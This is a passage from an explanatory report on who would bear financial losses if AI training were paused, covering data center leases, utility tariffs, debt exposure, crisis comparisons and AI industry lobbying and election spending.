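Company filings describe the risk in general terms. CoreWeave says in its report that trade controls and laws that "may become applicable to our business" could upset its forecasts. Anthropic goes further and warns in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down the danger, and reads it to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

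The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its mission of developing AI responsibly. Shareholders therefore have notice that Anthropic might accept a costly slowdown, or even ask for one.

Anthropic can pass little of the cost on to its own customers, many of whom can leave at any time. Kahn reports that in June 2026 those customers had committed to buy only about $10.8 billion of its services in the future, while Anthropic had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing. If a pause made Anthropic's models less attractive than those of a foreign rival that the pause didn't cover, its revenue would fall long before its cloud bills did.

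Investors had a warning in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Anthropic's models. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming. A court might likewise find that a new law was foreseeable, and a company's own warnings to investors could make it harder for the company to argue otherwise.

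According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings early and put off the larger spending on chips. By the end of June, it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started. Where those leases cover only a building, Anthropic could limit its losses in a pause by ordering fewer chips. It would still owe rent, but would avoid buying the equipment that loses value fastest.

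### When electricity customers pay

Some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. They require Anthropic to pay for computing whether or not it uses it, and to cover fuel costs without a cap. Some of the planned sites will have their own gas-fired plants. If Anthropic kept paying, it would bear the loss on a plant it no longer needed. If it defaulted, the plant's owners and lenders would have to find another buyer for the power, which might be impossible if the plant had no grid connection.

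When a regulated utility builds for a data center, the loss can reach households that have nothing to do with AI. Entergy, the utility that serves Hyperion, is building three gas plants under a 15-year power contract. Earthjustice says the only customer that signed the contract was Laidley, which Meta used to own and Beignet now owns. Earthjustice describes a deal in which Meta guarantees its rent and other payments to Blue Owl. If Meta left Hyperion in 2033, Laidley could still owe Entergy for power but would have no rent coming in. Households would then be protected only by whatever separate security Entergy had obtained from Meta. Earthjustice asked the regulator to investigate the new arrangement and review whether Entergy had acted prudently.

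Minimum-payment tariffs are meant to keep such costs with the data center. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved one for AEP Ohio. New data centers that need more than 25 megawatts must pay each month for at least 85 percent of the power they said they would need, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four years to build up to full use. Developers must also show that they can afford the payments, and they must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

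The tariff also discouraged speculative requests. After it took effect, AEP Ohio's queue of proposed data centers shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. A developer that had asked several utilities for power but intended to build at only one site now had a reason to withdraw its other requests before the utilities built anything to serve them.

But 12 years of payments don't cover the full cost of equipment that lasts much longer. Suppose a utility spends $400 million on lines and substations for a 200-megawatt campus. To recover the money over 20 years with an 8 percent return, it needs about $41 million a year. If the campus never draws any power but pays 85 percent of that amount each year for 12 years, its payments are worth about $261 million today. The remaining $139 million, about a third of the cost, would fall on other customers or the utility's shareholders unless someone else used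 the connection. The shortfall would be larger if the minimum payment started low and rose over the first four years, or if the developer went bankrupt.

Anthropic has publicly promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centers, including the cost of grid upgrades. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of payments under another company's power contract. Both promises depend on Anthropic's ability to pay, which a long pause would weaken.

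A pause would probably hurt utilities less than a collapse in demand for AI, because chips that switch from training to inference still use electricity. Utilities would lose most on campuses planned for later generations of models, if they had already started building power plants and lines to serve those campuses.

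## Whether the losses could threaten the financial system

Contracts determine who bears a loss first. The loss becomes a financial crisis only if those people and companies can't absorb it and lenders then fail or stop lending to borrowers with no connection to AI. Even without a crisis, AI losses could cause a recession, because companies would stop building data centers and households would spend less as their shares fell.

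### Falling share prices and household spending

People who own shares spend a little less when prices fall, typically a few cents a year for each dollar lost, though economists' estimates vary. Companies that supply the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November 2026. At three cents per dollar, that would reduce spending by about $126 billion a year, or 0.4 percent of American GDP. The effect on the United States is probably smaller, because foreigners own many of these shares. Schmedders also reports that AI stocks rallied at the end of November, and people tend to wait to see whether a fall lasts before they change their spending.

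A strict pause could do much more damage. In McCluskey's model of a two-year pause, losses across sectors total $20 trillion. If spending fell by three cents for each dollar lost, it would drop by $600 billion a year, nearly 2 percent of American GDP. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), similarly estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the one in 2000 would cost American households over $20 trillion and take about two percentage points off economic growth.

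Technology share prices reflect high expectations that companies could easily miss. In a November letter to two members of the European Parliament, Lagarde (2026), president of the European Central Bank (ECB), notes that analysts expect earnings per share at the technology companies in the S&P 500 to grow about 45 percent a year for the next three to five years. At that rate, earnings would triple in three years and rise more than sixfold in five, so a company that doubled its earnings in three years would still fall far short.

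In Europe, Lagarde expects most of the harm to come through falling share prices and market contagion, because European investors hold little AI debt for now. Their holdings may grow, as Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports that AI companies are increasingly borrowing in euros, which directly exposes European investors to losses if those companies can't repay.

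### Falling investment and output

Economic growth depends on how much investment rises from one year to the next. The five hyperscalers' capital investments should roughly double in 2026, to over $800 billion. The increase equals about 1.25 percent of American GDP, although some of the money goes to sites abroad and much of it buys imported equipment. If the companies spent $800 billion again in 2027, their investment would add nothing to that year's growth.

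If their spending instead fell by 60 percent, as telecom carriers' did between 2000 and 2002, it would drop by $480 billion, or 1.5 percent of GDP. Assuming half of that money would have bought imports, the direct loss to American output would be about 0.75 percent of GDP, and suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere would bear the rest. The telecom cut equaled about 0.7 percent of American GDP before subtracting imports.

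Some economists think the United States depends on this spending much more than these sums suggest. According to Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*, AI infrastructure was driving nearly all observed American growth by late 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh says the country would "basically be in a recession" without data centers. This probably overstates the dependence, since some of the workers, electricity and money would otherwise have gone to other projects. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) suggests that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world. If so, an AI slump would make borrowing cheaper for everyone else, which would offset part of the damage.

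The IMF modeled a mild version of such a slump in January 2026. In its scenario, AI share prices fall moderately and borrowing becomes harder, which reduces global growth that year by 0.4 percentage points. That would be a noticeable slowdown but not a global recession.

Falling investment hurts the economy but helps the hyperscalers' lenders. When a hyperscaler stops building, construction workers and equipment makers lose income, but the hyperscaler keeps the cash and becomes more likely to repay its debts.

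### Who holds the debt

The Federal Reserve examined data center financing in detail for the first time in its November report on financial stability. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that borrowers issued over $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing made up 31 percent of the year's investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe) from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

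| Holder | What it holds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Largest American banks | Exposure to big technology firms, data center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities | Close to $1 trillion |
| Investors in public debt | Debt tied to advanced computing | Over $1.1 trillion |
| Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders | The riskier parts of data center developers' debt | No reliable total |
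| Pension funds | Shares, bonds and some private loans | No reliable total |

The rows overlap because two lenders can count the same risk. For example, a bank may lend to a private credit fund, which raises money from investors and makes loans that don't trade publicly, and the fund may then lend to a data center.

American banks could probably absorb a large AI loss. Their $1 trillion of exposure includes loans to companies as strong as Microsoft and to utilities with millions of other customers. If they still lost 20 percent of it, the loss would be $200 billion. By comparison, the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test assumed that share prices halved, house prices fell by a third and unemployment reached 10 percent. The 22 banks tested would lose about $550 billion in total under those conditions, but all would keep more capital than the rules require. The test didn't include a collapse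 of AI borrowers, which would come on top of some of these losses.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) likewise finds that euro area banks have no material exposure to a fall in AI assets. The main concern it raises is banks' strong links with funds and other lenders that are materially exposed.

Those lenders are harder to assess. CoreWeave's $7.5 billion loan came from funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle, along with CDPQ, which manages pension money in Canada. Schmedders also found about $40 million of CoreWeave's bonds in a Fidelity mutual fund, but they made up just over 1.6 percent of the portfolio, so the fund's investors would lose little if the bonds became worthless. A life insurer that had borrowed heavily and held many data center loans could be in much more trouble. 樊 (2026) notes in *美联储重磅报告*, a summary of the Federal Reserve's report, that leverage at the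 largest life insurers is historically high.

### Trillions in promises

The Federal Reserve counts over $3 trillion in future payment commitments at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. More than $1 trillion of this is for leases that haven't started, and more than $2 trillion is for take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. The seven companies' ordinary debt should exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

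The ECB's total is more than $4 trillion, partly because it includes Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026). The Bank of England's figure for the hyperscalers is also slightly above $4 trillion, but it includes debt they have already issued, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The three totals measure different things, so it would be wrong to add them together.

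The risk is smaller than these numbers suggest. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Federal Reserve's total from the companies' own filings and found that most of it was for their own leases and orders, while only about 4 percent was for guarantees of other companies' obligations. The total is also a maximum, and it doesn't discount payments due far in the future. Nvidia's largest guarantee, up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, pays out only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay, and it shrinks over 20 years.

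A company's own leases can still cause trouble, because it owes rent even on buildings it no longer needs. The companies' income is the best protection. The five hyperscalers' operations bring in a little less than the $800 billion they are investing this year, and Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter. The seven companies' combined income is probably around $1 trillion a year, so they could in principle repay all their ordinary debt in less than a year. Covering the $3 trillion of promises as well would take about four years in total.

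A paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that companies that build data centers were borrowing more because they were spending nearly everything they took in, while chipmakers still paid for their own expansion, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). A hyperscaler can stop ordering new data centers, but a neocloud with loans due next year still has to repay them.

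### Forced sales and refinancing

Losses can spread to investments that have nothing to do with AI when their owners have borrowed to buy them. Suppose a hedge fund owns assets worth *A* and keeps them at *L* times its own money. If the assets fall in value by a share *x*, the fund has to sell

$$S=(L-1)\,x\,A$$

to get back to the same ratio. A fund with $100 million of assets and $20 million of its own money has an *L* of five. If its assets fall by 5 percent, it loses $5 million and must sell another $20 million. It will sell whatever it can sell quickly, which may be government bonds rather than AI debt. Those sales push prices down further, and other funds then have to sell too. A fund that hasn't borrowed has an *L* of one and doesn't have to sell anything.

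Hedge fund leverage is at its highest since the Federal Reserve's records began in 2013, and a small number of funds account for much of it, 樊 reports. Market participants told the Bank of England that hedge funds reducing their borrowing had contributed to a rise in interest rates on French government debt in 2026. That rise began with concerns about France's public finances, not AI, and had little effect on other countries. But many of the same funds could face an AI slump.

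Private credit funds are vulnerable to withdrawals because their loans take years to repay, but some of the funds let investors take money out every few months. Shares in business development companies, a type of American fund that lends to smaller businesses, have recently fallen in price. Investors are taking out more than they put in, and funds are limiting withdrawals. These limits prevent a rush to sell loans at low prices, but an investor who can't get money out of one fund may sell something else, and the funds have less to lend to new data centers.

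Credit downgrades can also force investors to sell. Many insurers and bond funds can hold few or no junk bonds, which rating agencies consider risky. If the agencies downgrade a large borrower's bonds to junk, these investors have to sell them, even if they expect to be repaid.

AI companies can also raise other companies' borrowing costs by borrowing so much themselves. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as last year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In Europe, ECB staff have so far found only small, temporary effects on similar corporate bonds and no significant effect on government borrowing costs, Lagarde writes.

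### The strains of 2026

On July 9, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above junk. S&P said it had "continually underestimated" how much Oracle would need for its investments and leases. By then, Oracle's shares had fallen to $114 from a peak of over $300 in September 2025, according to The Stack. Other hyperscalers have more room to borrow. S&P estimated in May that Alphabet could add $180 billion of net debt before it risked a downgrade.

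S&P also changed its outlook on Meta to negative, meaning that a downgrade had become more likely. It did the same for the special-purpose vehicles behind the Hyperion campus and a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas. The two projects have different lenders and owners, with Blue Owl's funds owning most of Hyperion and BlackRock's funds owning most of the El Paso project. But both depend on Meta's promises, so one decision about Meta affected about $39.5 billion of project debt. Buying both projects' bonds therefore did little to spread an investor's risk.

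By late October, Pimco's funds had already sold about half of their Hyperion debt and half of a $10 billion investment in a data center for Oracle. The sales came to about $14 billion, and Schmedders says Pimco made a profit on them. Bond prices later fell as AI companies issued huge amounts of new debt. Pimco wasn't forced to sell, and other investors were willing to buy, so the market was working in October. But the sales only passed the risk to other investors, and it is now harder to tell who holds it.

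Credit markets as a whole were calm until at least late October. The Federal Reserve reports that the extra interest investors demanded on investment-grade corporate bonds had hardly changed since spring, while the extra interest on riskier bonds had risen slightly. Both were below their long-term medians. The Federal Reserve's data end on October 28, before the market fall of November 5, but the Bank of England looked at the markets several weeks later. It found that hedge fund borrowing and other weaknesses had made some price moves larger, but that problems had rarely spread from one market to another and the British financial system had held up well.

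The year's events are therefore fairly good evidence that investors can lose several trillion dollars on AI shares without a credit crisis. They are weaker evidence about defaults, because the large customers kept paying. But when the Federal Reserve asked 23 contacts at banks, funds and advisory firms in September and October about the main risks to the financial system, 87 percent named AI. That was more than named any other risk, and up from 50 percent in the previous survey.

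### 2000 or 2008?

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, but the American recession in 2001 was short and mild, and no major American bank failed. The mortgage losses that led to the 2008 crisis were at first much smaller, yet they nearly brought down the banking system. Shareholders bore most of the losses when the Nasdaq fell, whereas the mortgage losses hit banks and funds that had borrowed most of the money they invested, often for only days or weeks. When their lenders refused to renew the loans, they had to sell assets for whatever they could get.

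| | 2000 | 2008 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses first | Shareholders | Banks and funds with little money of their own | Shareholders, then lenders to neoclouds and weaker projects |
| Loans that lenders can quickly withdraw | Few | A great many | Few for data centers, but many at hedge funds |
| Income of the main borrowers | Weak at many new companies | Homeowners often relied on rising house prices | Strong at most hyperscalers, weak at neoclouds and labs |
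| Hidden obligations | Some, most famously at the energy trader Enron | Very large | Very large |

The ECB's researchers emphasize the similarities with 2008. As Lichtenberg explains, companies have again made promises that work like debt but don't appear as debt in their accounts. In December 2007, Citigroup had to take back $49 billion of assets from vehicles it had set up to keep them off its books. This time, the ECB expects the obligations to appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets gradually, as leases begin, and the companies' credit ratings to suffer if earnings disappoint.

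The researchers also point to circular financing, such as Nvidia's funding of its own customers. This kind of financing can affect profits as well as orders. Alphabet and Amazon, for example, report gains when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value, and they would report losses if the stakes fell.

But the assets that Citigroup took back relied on short-term loans. Hyperion's bonds mature in 2049, and bondholders can't demand early repayment just because they are worried. If Meta's credit weakened, they would have losses on paper, but the project wouldn't need to refinance immediately. AI debt is also much smaller than mortgage debt was. Americans owed over $10 trillion on their homes in 2007, when the economy was less than half its current size in dollars. The public debt tied to advanced computing is about a tenth of that mortgage debt, although private loans would add to it. Banks also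 have far more capital now than in 2007.

A crash in 2026 would probably look more like the one in 2000. Shareholders would take most of the loss, some neoclouds and developers would fail, and their lenders would lose money. This could be wrong mainly because too many supposedly separate investments depend on the same few tenants. Schmedders argues that if a tech giant cut its spending plans, even without defaulting, investors could mark down its suppliers' shares, its landlords' bonds and private loans all at once, and lenders might then refuse to refinance other projects. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr similarly warned that investors may sell more in a panic when they can't tell where the risk is.

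The comparison could also change quickly. If borrowers keep adding AI debt at this year's pace of about $800 billion a year and repay little of it, the public total could approach $3 trillion by the end of 2028. The Bank for International Settlements working paper on the AI investment race predicts that racing to build with borrowed money makes a bust more likely, so a crisis like 2008 would be more plausible by then.

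### What if a government causes the shock?

Official assessments mostly consider what would happen if investors lost confidence in AI, and no central bank appears to have published a scenario for a pause. Lagarde names competition from a cheaper open-source model and shortages of energy, chips or grid connections as possible triggers. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB's November review mentions cheaper models and financing worries. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* warns of long-term structural changes beyond a sudden fall in prices, but its summary doesn't mention regulation. Fed chair Kevin Warsh says Federal Reserve staff have begun to model AI scenarios that range from a growth boom to a disappointment.

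Some of these triggers resemble new regulation. A shortage of grid connections has much the same effect as a building moratorium, since both stop new data centers and leave existing ones running. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, lists weaker public trust among the risks to AI investment, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). A public that distrusts AI is more likely to vote for limits on it. The Bank of England also says that uncertainty about the pace of data center construction has already made share prices more volatile.

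Unlike an ordinary loss of confidence, a pause would affect every lab under the rule on the same day, and investors couldn't end it by changing their minds. Central banks could make borrowing cheaper, but that wouldn't make training legal again. However, most leases would continue, and if the hyperscalers cut this year's $800 billion of investment by 40 percent, they would free up $320 billion a year for rent and debts.

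The labs would be in a worse position because Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay far more than they take in. They need investors to believe in much larger future revenue, and a long pause would put that revenue in doubt. If OpenAI couldn't raise money and stopped paying, Oracle could lose about $320 billion of expected revenue, roughly half its backlog, while still owing rent on the data centers it had leased to serve OpenAI. Oracle's rating is already the lowest investment grade, so its bonds could quickly become junk, and insurers and bond funds that had never lent to an AI lab would have to sell them.

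## How the risk of loss shapes lobbying on AI rules

A company that could lose billions of dollars from a new rule has good reason to spend money on stopping it. Each new data center adds to the possible losses, which could make AI harder to regulate. But other motives also shape companies' positions on regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for limits on their own work, even though they have promised to pay far more for computing than they earn.

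### Who should lobby, and for what

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few people with a lot at stake often defeat a much larger group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost one company $6 billion and give 100 million households $100 each in benefits, or $10 billion in total. The company could sensibly spend up to $60 million to make the rule one percentage point less likely to pass. That change would cost each household an expected $1, which hardly justifies a phone call, and each household would rather leave the work to others.

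A company's stake depends on what else it can do with its assets. Economists call an asset specific if it is worth much less in any other use. In the loss formula, such an asset has a low *A*, so its owner loses more when a rule ends its current use.

In *Asset Specificity and the Political Behavior of Firms*, Alt, Carlsen and colleagues (1999) studied Norwegian firms seeking government subsidies in the 1980s. They treated a firm's assets as more specific if it did a lot of research and if its workers would struggle to move to other jobs. Managers and workers at firms with more specific assets were more likely to approach the government together, even after controlling for firm size and exports. Governments seem to respond, too. In *Asset Specificity, Corporate Protection and Trade Policy*, Egerod and Justesen (2022) looked at 19 jurisdictions and found that firms with more specific assets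 received more protection from foreign competition.

Climate researchers have extended this idea to whole economies. E-International Relations' *Asset Revaluation and Beyond* discusses a model by the political scientists Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Tom Hale. In the model, owners of assets that climate policy threatens, such as oil fields, fight owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. Valuable assets bring political influence, so a policy that lowers the value of oil fields also weakens their owners' later opposition. The University of Toronto's *Existential Politics*, a summary of a later book by Green, adds that owners of green assets are still few and politically weak.

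AI companies are harder to sort into two sides, because one rule can hurt a company while another helps it. If companies care only about their assets, the earlier examples of pauses, building moratoria and export controls suggest they would take the following positions.

| Company | Pause on training | Building moratorium | Limits on chip exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Strongly oppose | Strongly oppose | Strongly oppose |
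| Neoclouds | Oppose, because rents fall and debts don't | Oppose if they need new sites to grow | Mostly support, because chips become easier to buy |
| Hyperscalers | Divided, because they also save on construction | Divided, because their existing sites gain value | Mostly support |
| Frontier labs | Oppose, because they still owe for the computing | Oppose, because computing becomes scarcer | Mostly support |
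| Utilities | Little at stake at first | Strongly oppose | Little at stake |

### Lobbying in Washington

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. The next table shows what six companies spent on federal lobbying across all issues from April to June 2026. The figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

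| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

This ranking doesn't match the companies' exposure to AI rules. Nvidia gets over 90 percent of its revenue from data centers but spent about a fifth as much as Meta. At its latest rate of profit, Nvidia earns $1.25 million in about two and a half minutes. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again spent the most in the third quarter, at $5.9 million. However, Meta also has many other issues before Congress, such as children's online safety.

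Lobbying totals can also miss the most effective kind of influence, since a chief executive who can call the president may not need many lobbyists. Nvidia's lobbying spending fell from $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.4 million in the fourth, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump said the company could sell its H200 chip to China.

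The trend in lobbying spending fits the theory better than the ranking does. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the industry's investments grew rapidly over the same period. But the threat of regulation also grew, and members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills. Anthropic also had an urgent problem unrelated to its data centers, because June's export controls had taken its models offline. Any company in these circumstances would hire more lobbyists, regardless of the assets it owned.

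### Nvidia and chip exports

Nvidia opposes export controls, as its exposure to them would suggest. In January 2025, it attacked the Biden administration's plan to limit chip sales to most of the world. That May, soon after the H20 license requirement cost the company $4.5 billion, Jensen Huang called the controls on China a failure, arguing that they pushed Chinese customers toward Chinese chips. This may well be true, but Nvidia also has a financial interest in convincing Congress of it.

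The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal, is a better test because it affected large companies in opposite ways. It would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it. Microsoft publicly supported it, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly told Senate staff that it did too. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defense bill. The three companies divided according to whether they mainly sell Nvidia's chips or buy them, which a general dislike of regulation would not explain. Microsoft and Amazon may also have had sincere concerns about China.

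It is hard to tell whether the risk of lost sales shapes Nvidia's view of an AI slowdown. In June 2025, its CEO, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said about AI. Nvidia has a financial reason to reject warnings that could reduce chip orders, but many researchers who own no chip shares also reject them.

### The campaign to override state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The proposal was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but it included no federal rules to replace the state ones. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that states that didn't comply would have lost access to $500 million in new broadband funding. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

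OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws. Amazon complained about a patchwork of rules but didn't ask for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic didn't mention it. A consultant who advised the provision's opponents told Obsolete that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz fought state safety rules the most aggressively. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban, calling it "far too blunt an instrument."

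These positions have little to do with who owns the data centers. Microsoft and Amazon own far more data centers than OpenAI, yet they asked for less. A tech lobbyist told Obsolete that the ban came mainly from Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups. The companies' positions moved closer together later, when a lobbyist working for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta reportedly pushed for the ban.

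Most of the state laws couldn't have stranded chip investments. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted over 200 that the ban would probably have overridden, and state attorneys general warned that it would void protections against explicit AI-generated images, deceptive deepfakes and automated phone scams. Even the tougher safety bills, such as New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of powerful models to test them and assess their risks, would leave the chips running. The cost of complying with many different laws and a general belief that governments should leave new technology alone are both better explanations for the campaign than fear of stranded assets.

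### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

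The money came from two opposing camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit, on the condition that the money not go toward elections.

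Campaign Legal Center singles out labs, their executives and venture capitalists as donors, but not chipmakers, neoclouds or utilities, which have more money tied up in physical equipment. Investors and lab executives can still lose a lot of money from regulation, because the value of their shares depends on rapid growth, as it does in McCluskey's model of a pause. Fear of losing that growth explains the donations better than fear of stranded hardware does.

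The two camps fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. In the Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's count, made before the general election, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not clearly give Leading the Future an ally.

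The networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The largest amount in any of those races supported Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whom her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called "Data Center Darline." Andrews won despite $4.8 million in AI money for Graham by Stan's count, or $4.1 million according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Anthropic's side also had mixed results. Public First helped unseat a Republican in Colorado, but a candidate it had backed in an Alabama primary lost in November.

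The high success rates that political groups often claim can be misleading. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose strategy the AI groups copied, said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats. Such donations may still buy goodwill from people who were going to win anyway.

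In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win key races. Olson's argument works best when the public isn't paying attention, but many voters were paying attention by November.

### Campaigns for local data centers

Developers and utilities have strong reasons to lobby near their chosen sites, since they can't move a substation to a town with more favorable rules. Cama (2026), in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, found that the number of companies and groups reporting federal lobbying on data centers doubled in a year. Utilities and technology companies spent millions lobbying California state officials while the legislature considered several data center bills, according to Holtzclaw (2026), in *Big Tech Spending Big to Battle Data Center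 Backlash*. This fits the prediction for utilities, which earn a return on the lines and plants they build, though they also lobby heavily on matters unrelated to AI.

Companies have also tried to win over communities directly. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have made voluntary promises about their data centers' local effects, including Microsoft's pledge not to raise electricity prices. In April 2026, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that Amazon's cloud division and Google had made no equivalent pledge, and that residents could not check whether companies were keeping their promises.

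So far, the opponents have done better. They won nearly all of November's local ballot measures, and a Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area. Olson's theory can explain this as well. The harms of a data center, such as noise and heavy water use, affect a few thousand neighbors who already know each other. They have much more reason to organize than the national public, whose members might each gain a little from safer AI. This may be why campaigns against data centers have won more than campaigns to limit AI models.

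### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, Trump met AI executives at the White House and announced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Attendees included Brockman, Amodei, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies agreed to keep strong internal controls, have outside auditors check whether their systems behave as intended, and work to prevent their models from hacking into other systems.

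TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding," with no stated penalty for breaking it. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier that month, Trump had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

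At the same event, Trump repeated to reporters his support for rapid data center construction and promised that the companies would make "massive contributions to communities." The reported terms of the accord cover only safety, and Trump had backed data centers long before the meeting, including with a July 2025 order to speed up their permits. His support therefore doesn't appear to have been given in exchange for the companies' safety commitments.

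Nothing in the accord would idle a chip or delay a building, and audits cost very little compared with a data center. The theory predicts roughly this deal, because companies with different assets would struggle to agree on anything stricter. Electoral politics also predicts it. The midterms were five weeks away, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. A voluntary accord let Trump respond without restricting an industry he supported.

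Donations may have helped some of the guests get access. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump. But Amodei also attended, and Anthropic had backed the side that wants stricter rules.

### Why labs with huge bills ask for limits

Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments are about 11 times its yearly revenue at October's rate. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, even though this exposure gives Anthropic more reason than most companies to oppose one. OpenAI agreed and paused training of its most capable models, and in November both companies proposed legal limits.

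The simplest explanation is that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic believe AI is dangerous. OpenAI's pause is better evidence of this than any essay, because the company gave up training time on its best models while rivals kept working. Anthropic opposed the ban on state AI laws when much of the industry wanted it, and has supported groups that favor stricter rules. But both companies have wavered before. The AI Now Institute notes that Altman called regulation "essential" before Congress in 2023, and that OpenAI was lobbying against a minor safety provision 15 months later. Anthropic at first opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill in that dispute, and later said only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

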